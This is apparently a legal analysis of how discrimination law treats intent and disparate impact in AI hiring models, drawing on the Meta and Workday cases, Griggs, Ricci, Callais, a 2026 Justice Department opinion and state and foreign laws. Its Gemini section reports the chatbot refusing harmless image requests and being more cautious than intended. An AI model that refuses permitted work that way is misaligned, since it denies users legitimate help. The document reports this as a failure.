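The employees were having trouble showing that Meta had used AI in the decisions at all, a more basic question than motive. Meta's answer does not fully settle that question, because the employees also allege that AI helped with performance reviews, and past ratings were among Meta's neutral criteria. A manager could choose every name personally and still rely on a score that penalised leave. To show intent, the employees would then have to prove that somebody kept the score because it penalised leave. Their best evidence of motive may be one man's claim, unrelated to software, that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected.

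The Meta workers may never test these claims in open court. Like most American workers, they had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, where confidentiality can keep other employees from seeing one employee's evidence (Reuters, 2026, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*). At a hearing on August 24, Judge Orrick said the record did not persuade him that the workers were likely to win. He suggested they could seek an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

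### Why a developer might prefer not to test

Suppose two developers sell identical hiring models that advance far fewer women than men. One finds the gap in testing and releases its model anyway, while the other never tests. They harm the same number of women, but only the first has created a document showing that it knew. Awareness is evidence of intent under discrimination law, though not intent itself, and it can be enough for liability or punitive damages under other laws. Because test results can be used against a developer in these ways, a cautious lawyer might advise both companies not to test.

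Following that advice carries risks. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on what the developer knew, and a developer that never tests its model cannot fix the problem before someone sues. Deliberately avoiding a test after a warning can also count as knowledge. But a company that worries mainly about punitive damages may still prefer not to test.

The Workday ruling offers companies a way to test their models without giving claimants the results. But Workday kept its tests private by limiting them to people who needed them for legal advice. The engineers who could repair a model may not be among those people, and lawyers who share the results more widely risk losing legal privilege. A company could therefore learn about its legal risk without fixing its model.

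### Protected tests, compulsory records and presumptions

Congress could explicitly protect test results, on condition that the company fixes what it finds. Credit law has done this since 1996. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from claimants if it takes appropriate corrective action on any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. Running a model on invented applicants would arguably qualify, but counting past approvals by sex would not. The objection is that people already harmed lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could let claimants see the results but stop them from using the company's prompt correction of a problem as proof of intent.

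Under California employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, what the tests found and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers less reason to avoid testing. The rule works less well when the tests are privileged, because the claimant may know only that the company ran them.

Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal depends on compulsory records. The California regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The Workday applicants complained that the company had not kept audit data from 2023 and 2024, a loss such a duty should prevent. The usual objection is the cost of storing every version of a model, since a developer may train hundreds. To reduce that cost, the developer could store only the serious candidates in full and keep just the code, data and random seeds for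 the rest. A rule can preserve training data and rejected models, but it cannot make managers record motives such as a preference for men. This is a harder problem than cost, because people who know a court may read their notes will write fewer candid ones.

A third answer is to make the company disprove fault. Hilbert proposes presuming that a system is defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under a related rule in a European Union directive due to apply from December 9, 2026, a court presumes that a product, including software, was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The directive covers injuries and damage to property or data, not discrimination in hiring.

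These presumptions concern defects, and extending them to intent would be a bigger step. A rule that presumed a discriminatory purpose from a foreseeable gap would rely on the argument *Feeney* rejected, and an honest developer might struggle to prove that nobody on a team of 50 had a bad motive. A presumption that applies only when a developer has destroyed or withheld records it had a duty to keep is easier to defend, because the developer can avoid it by keeping them. Federal courts can already tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. If a model has disappeared, a claimant may therefore have to prove that the developer destroyed it to keep it from her before she gets any help proving harmful intent.

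## Rules that look at effects, and what happens when developers correct a disparity

Disparate-impact law and some newer AI statutes let a claimant challenge a model's effects without proving the developer's intent. These rules also give developers a reason to monitor how a model affects each group and to adjust it. People disadvantaged by the adjustment may then sue for intentional discrimination.

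### *Griggs* and the three steps

The Supreme Court created disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department of one of its plants. When Title VII took effect, the company began to require a high-school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without a diploma who had got those jobs before the new rules were doing them well.

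The lower courts found that the company had no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because neither requirement measured whether someone could do the work. The Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

In 1989 the Court made these cases harder to win by holding in *Wards Cove* that the employer only had to offer evidence of a business reason, while the workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991 and wrote the three steps of a disparate-impact case into Title VII: the claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer proves business necessity, and the claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative.

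The second step puts the burden on the side that has the records. An accurate model can still fail that step. If a developer trains a model to predict which applicants past recruiters would have hired, high accuracy shows that the model imitates those recruiters well, not that it picks good employees.

### Why models may suit the rule better than recruiters do

Many legal scholars think this framework fits algorithms badly and that Congress needs to write new law. Kim and Eisler think it fits algorithms better than it fits people, and they base this view on three properties of algorithms.

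The first is consistency. A manager may judge two identical CVs differently depending on her mood or the time of day, whereas a model applies the same criteria to everyone. A language model's answers vary from run to run, but they come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across thousands of applicants is stable enough to measure.

Replicability, the ability to run a model again, helps the claimant at every step. The court in the Workday case called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy", which meets the requirement to identify a particular practice. At the second step, the employer must defend specific features and weights, whereas a company with human recruiters can cite their overall judgment in vague terms. Kim and Eisler add that a company whose engineers cannot explain the model will find it even harder to defend. At the third step, a claimant can propose removing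 a feature and measure the result, which nobody can do with a manager's thinking.

Kim and Eisler use "flatness" to mean that a model is a single process. A manager's decision mixes official criteria, prejudice, office culture and emotion, any of which could produce the disparity by itself. They call human thought the original black box, and point out that disparate-impact law deals with it by examining results.

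The argument is persuasive for one version of a model with one set of settings. But suppliers update their models, so people who applied in March and in June may have faced different ones, and Workday says its customers choose which features to switch on. Flatness is also a property of the finished model only. The people who built it had the usual mixture of reasons, so the argument helps a claimant who has to prove intent much less.

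If algorithms are such good targets, there ought to be many successful lawsuits against them, and there are not. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm screened them, and those who do know see only their own result, when they need the results for everyone by race or sex. The remedy they propose is to make disparities visible:

- Courts would let testers sue after sending invented applications, as the Supreme Court has allowed in housing cases since 1982.
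- Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report outcomes by protected group.
- Regulators could demand a system's overall results, without its source code.

Outcome reporting would probably help claimants most, because it doesn't depend on anyone first suspecting a problem. It would also make companies constantly check their results by race, which the Justice Department now objects to.

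### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office reasoned that nearly every job requirement or hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers that fear liability will choose their practices for their racial results, which is a form of discrimination. It concluded that because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the government may not pressure private companies to do so either.

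The opinion would keep disparate impact, but only as a way to detect hidden intent. The Office's phrase, "smoke out", comes from a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone in 2009. On this view, a disparity matters when the circumstances make intentional discrimination likely. For example, if an employer could reduce a disparity at no cost and refuses, it probably wants the disparity.

To limit liability to such cases, the Office rewrites all three steps. Claimants would have to show from the start of a case that the specific practice caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that their alternative works equally well. The biggest change is to the employer's defence. An employer would only have to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures would count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection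 to the job.

A hiring model would easily pass that test if it predicted job performance even slightly better than chance. Kim and Eisler's point about unexplainable models would then matter much less, since the employer would have little to explain. A claimant might still successfully challenge a penalty as arbitrary as the one Amazon's tool gave to CVs containing the word "women's".

This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the two things Duke Power required. The Office replies that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, despite the trial judge's finding of no intent. That is a fair comment on the facts, but the Supreme Court accepted the judge's finding and still ruled against the company.

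Critics also object to the Office of Legal Counsel's description of current law. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center points out that Title VII forbids unjustified practices, not disparities alone, because an employer can always defend a practice that predicts good work. The Center accuses the Office of ignoring more than 50 years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991. The Office's best answer is that justifying a practice is expensive. The EEOC's guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study, depending on its type, so an employer might find it cheaper to adjust the racial results. That is a good reason to simplify the guidelines, but a much weaker reason to read "necessity" as "convenience".

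Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. A later administration can also withdraw it. It had little immediate effect on investigations because the EEOC had already decided to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's enforcement plan and cited the biases that AI hiring tools can contain. Applicants who sue must now gather evidence without the agency's help.

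### *Louisiana v. Callais*

The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided six weeks earlier. A federal judge had held that Louisiana's 2022 congressional map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. The state drew a new map with a second such district, and other voters challenged it as racial discrimination. Six justices agreed with the challengers.

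Congress amended section 2 in 1982 to cover voting practices with discriminatory results, after the Court had read the original version as requiring a discriminatory purpose. The majority in *Callais* held that a state violates the amended section only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Stanford Law School article *Bang, Bang, Bang* says this reading makes the section merely restate the Constitution's existing ban on purposeful vote dilution.

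The Office would treat Title VII the same way, but only part of the reasoning applies there. Congress passed section 2 under its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only intentional discrimination in voting. The majority concluded that Congress could not use that power to ban mere disparate impact. Congress regulates private employers mainly under its power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. The worry that a law about effects pushes people to act on race applies more easily to Title VII.

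Another rule in *Callais*, on alternative maps, could matter a great deal for AI. The majority noted that computers now make it easy to find a map that meets all of a state's legitimate goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. A challenger must therefore produce such a map, and may not use race as a criterion in drawing it.

Suppose courts applied the same rule to hiring models. A claimant's expert could train many versions without using race and compare their results by race, much as the Court expects challengers to compare maps. But the expert could not train a model directly to shrink the racial gap, which would rule out some of the most effective methods. Other methods would remain, such as retraining with new random seeds, but Hays and colleagues found that the gains from these soon run out. The claimant could also change the features or the target for reasons unrelated to race,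 which may work better.

### Illinois and Colorado

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination because of a protected trait. The act covers recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal. The law firm Mayer Brown, in a note quoted in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, reads the law as saying that a violation depends on the outcome, not the intent. Texas's AI act, by contrast, provides that a disparate impact alone cannot prove a violation.

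The Illinois provision is one sentence long and leaves several questions open. It does not mention business necessity, so courts will have to decide whether an employer can justify a disparity. It refers to effects on "employees", so an employer might argue that it does not cover rejected applicants. That argument is weak, because it would give the words "recruitment" and "hiring" almost no effect. The provision also applies only to employers, so an applicant who wanted to sue the developer would need another legal basis.

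The same sentence bans using zip codes "as a proxy" for a protected trait. An employer may claim that this covers only deliberate use of zip codes to sort people by race. A claimant would answer that a model can use a zip code as a proxy without anyone having planned it, and the rest of the sentence supports her because it focuses on effects.

Colorado has moved away from such rules. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intended or not. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. When *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reviewed the new law in late November, it was still due to start on January 1, 2027.

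The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty to prevent discrimination. It requires a company to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. After an unfavourable decision, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for a human to review the decision.

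Section 6-1-1707, the most important part of the bill for intent, covers claims under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These rules would settle much of the argument in a case like Workday's, but they don't specify the state of mind a claimant must prove, which still depends on the discrimination law she sues under.

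Intent may also affect who gets investigated. When Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October, he said his office would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind the office and that nobody has defined those words.

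### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act treats aim and effect as alternatives. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm.

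This ban still contains a but-for test, but applies it to the effect on the user instead of the developer's motive. The system must have caused the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving. Some of them give up their jobs to stay online. In Texas, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and this developer had no such aim. A European regulator could rely on the effect, though the developer might argue that nobody had used the technique "purposefully".

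British law reaches a similar result for discrimination by a different route. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and a good motive is no defence. In the leading case, *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people who had reached the state pension age swim for free, intending to help those on low incomes. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay 75 pence and she swam for free. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the council had discriminated against him because he would have swum for free but for his sex.

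A British employer whose model took sex as an input and marked women down would struggle to defend itself by saying that it wanted only accuracy. The pension age worked like a direct use of sex because, at the age of 61, it separated men from women exactly. A career gap doesn't separate them exactly, since some men have one, so a claimant would normally have to allege indirect discrimination. This is the British counterpart of disparate impact, and an employer can justify it.

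The British rule also applies to well-meant corrections. An employer that gave every woman extra points to close a gap would be treating men less favourably because of their sex. British law allows some positive action, such as choosing the candidate from an under-represented group when two are equally qualified, but not extra points for everyone in a group.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a well-meant attempt to correct a racial disparity. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, as did 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The city had eight lieutenant vacancies and would have had to fill them from the ten highest scorers, all of whom were white. After heated public hearings, it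 threw out the results of both exams. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The city said it acted to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the city had intentionally discriminated, because it rejected the results on account of the successful candidates' race. Even a well-meaning employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative.

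The majority wrote that an employer may consider how to give every racial group a fair opportunity while it is still designing a test. The firefighters had studied for months, some at considerable expense, for an exam whose rules the city then abandoned. Applicants have no similar claim to a model that a developer considered and never released. A company that replaces its model halfway through a hiring round, after seeing which applicants it favors, is in a position much closer to New Haven's.

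The Justice Department's opinion goes further than *Ricci*. The Department argues that adopting even a neutral practice to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination, because it harms the members of the group that is "balanced down". Some of its support is weak, including a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about school admissions. But the EEOC may act on the view. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a post by a supporter of the opinion on the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that the agency will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims.

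The opinion would also weaken the defence that *Ricci* left open, which lets a developer justify a race-conscious correction by showing that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. If almost any business reason defeats such a case, hardly any developer could show that it would have lost.

### Google's Gemini images

Google's attempt to correct a disparity in AI-generated images failed publicly in February 2024. The company had added a tool for generating images of people to its chatbot Gemini, and users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers when they asked for German soldiers from 1943. It also produced inaccurate images of America's founders and refused some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

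Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, partly because its users live all over the world. The tuning had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

The first of the two causal links is easy to establish, because a wish about race led to the tuning, and Google admitted the second. But Google wanted variety in ordinary pictures, such as people walking a dog, and nothing in Raghavan's account suggests that anyone wanted images of Black soldiers in Hitler's army. Those images were a side effect, although testing a few historical requests would have revealed the problem.

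Nobody lost a job or a home because of the images, so employment and housing law gave users no claim. But if a developer told a hiring model to make every shortlist racially diverse, an applicant whom the model dropped to satisfy that instruction would have strong evidence of intentional discrimination, because the instruction refers to race.

### The three tests applied to a correction

The two versions of the hiring model from the earlier example can show how the tests apply. Model B, which ignores career gaps, advances 60 more women and ten fewer men than model A. This time the developer ships B, so at least ten men lose an interview they would have got under A.

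The table assumes that a court treats the wish to narrow the gap between men and women as a reason based on sex.

| Why the developer chose B | Sole intent | But-for | Motivating factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to narrow the gap | Met | Met | Met |
| To narrow the gap and to please clients who dislike penalties for career gaps, when the clients' wishes would have been enough | Not met | Not met | Met, but without damages if the developer proves the same-decision defence |
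| Because a check showed that career gaps do not predict good work | Not met | Not met | Not met |

In the last row, the developer dropped the feature because it did not work. It may have run the check only because it saw the gap, and one could then say that sex was a but-for cause of the change, but noticing a disparity harms no one. The maker of the health algorithm likewise changed its target because cost alone was a poor measure of need.

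Changing scores directly is much riskier. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court regarded the model as a test, a developer that lowered the passing score for women would probably break that rule, even if the change produced the same shortlist as model B.

### Is narrowing a gap a discriminatory reason?

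The three tests measure how much a reason mattered. They cannot determine whether wanting to narrow a gap is a forbidden reason, and the first two rows of the table depend on the answer.

The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that correcting a disparity is often not discrimination. Building a model involves many choices, and a designer can consider race in some of them without treating any applicant differently because of it. Model B applies the same rule to every man and woman. Since many equally accurate models usually exist, no applicant is entitled to the one that favours him. Model A was only the first version built, and calling the correction discrimination against men wrongly treats it as the neutral starting point.

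The other side can point to the two managers who shipped the same model, one of them because he preferred men. That model also applied one rule to everyone, but his motive still made the choice discriminatory. Suppose a third manager picks from the same 20 equally accurate versions, and chooses the one with a 3-point gap because it advances more women. He has also chosen a model for its results by sex, and some men lose interviews because of it. *Ames* confirmed that Title VII protects men on the same terms as women.

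*Feeney* offers a partial answer. The manager who preferred men wanted women to lose, while the third manager may have accepted the men's losses only as a side effect. This distinction is most convincing when the total number of interviews can rise, as it does with model B. If the number is fixed, each additional interview for a woman takes one from a man, and it is harder to call his loss a side effect. New Haven also had a fixed number of promotions to give.

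It is more useful to ask what the manager would have done if women had been ahead. If he would have narrowed that gap too, he was trying to remove a disparity; otherwise, he was favouring women. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably reject both motives, because it regards any deliberate racial balancing as discrimination, but a court that follows *Ricci* on the design of tests could accept the first. The distinction matters in practice now that newer models more often favour women. A developer that has corrected gaps in both directions, and kept the records, will have much better evidence of its motive than one that corrects only the gaps that favour men.
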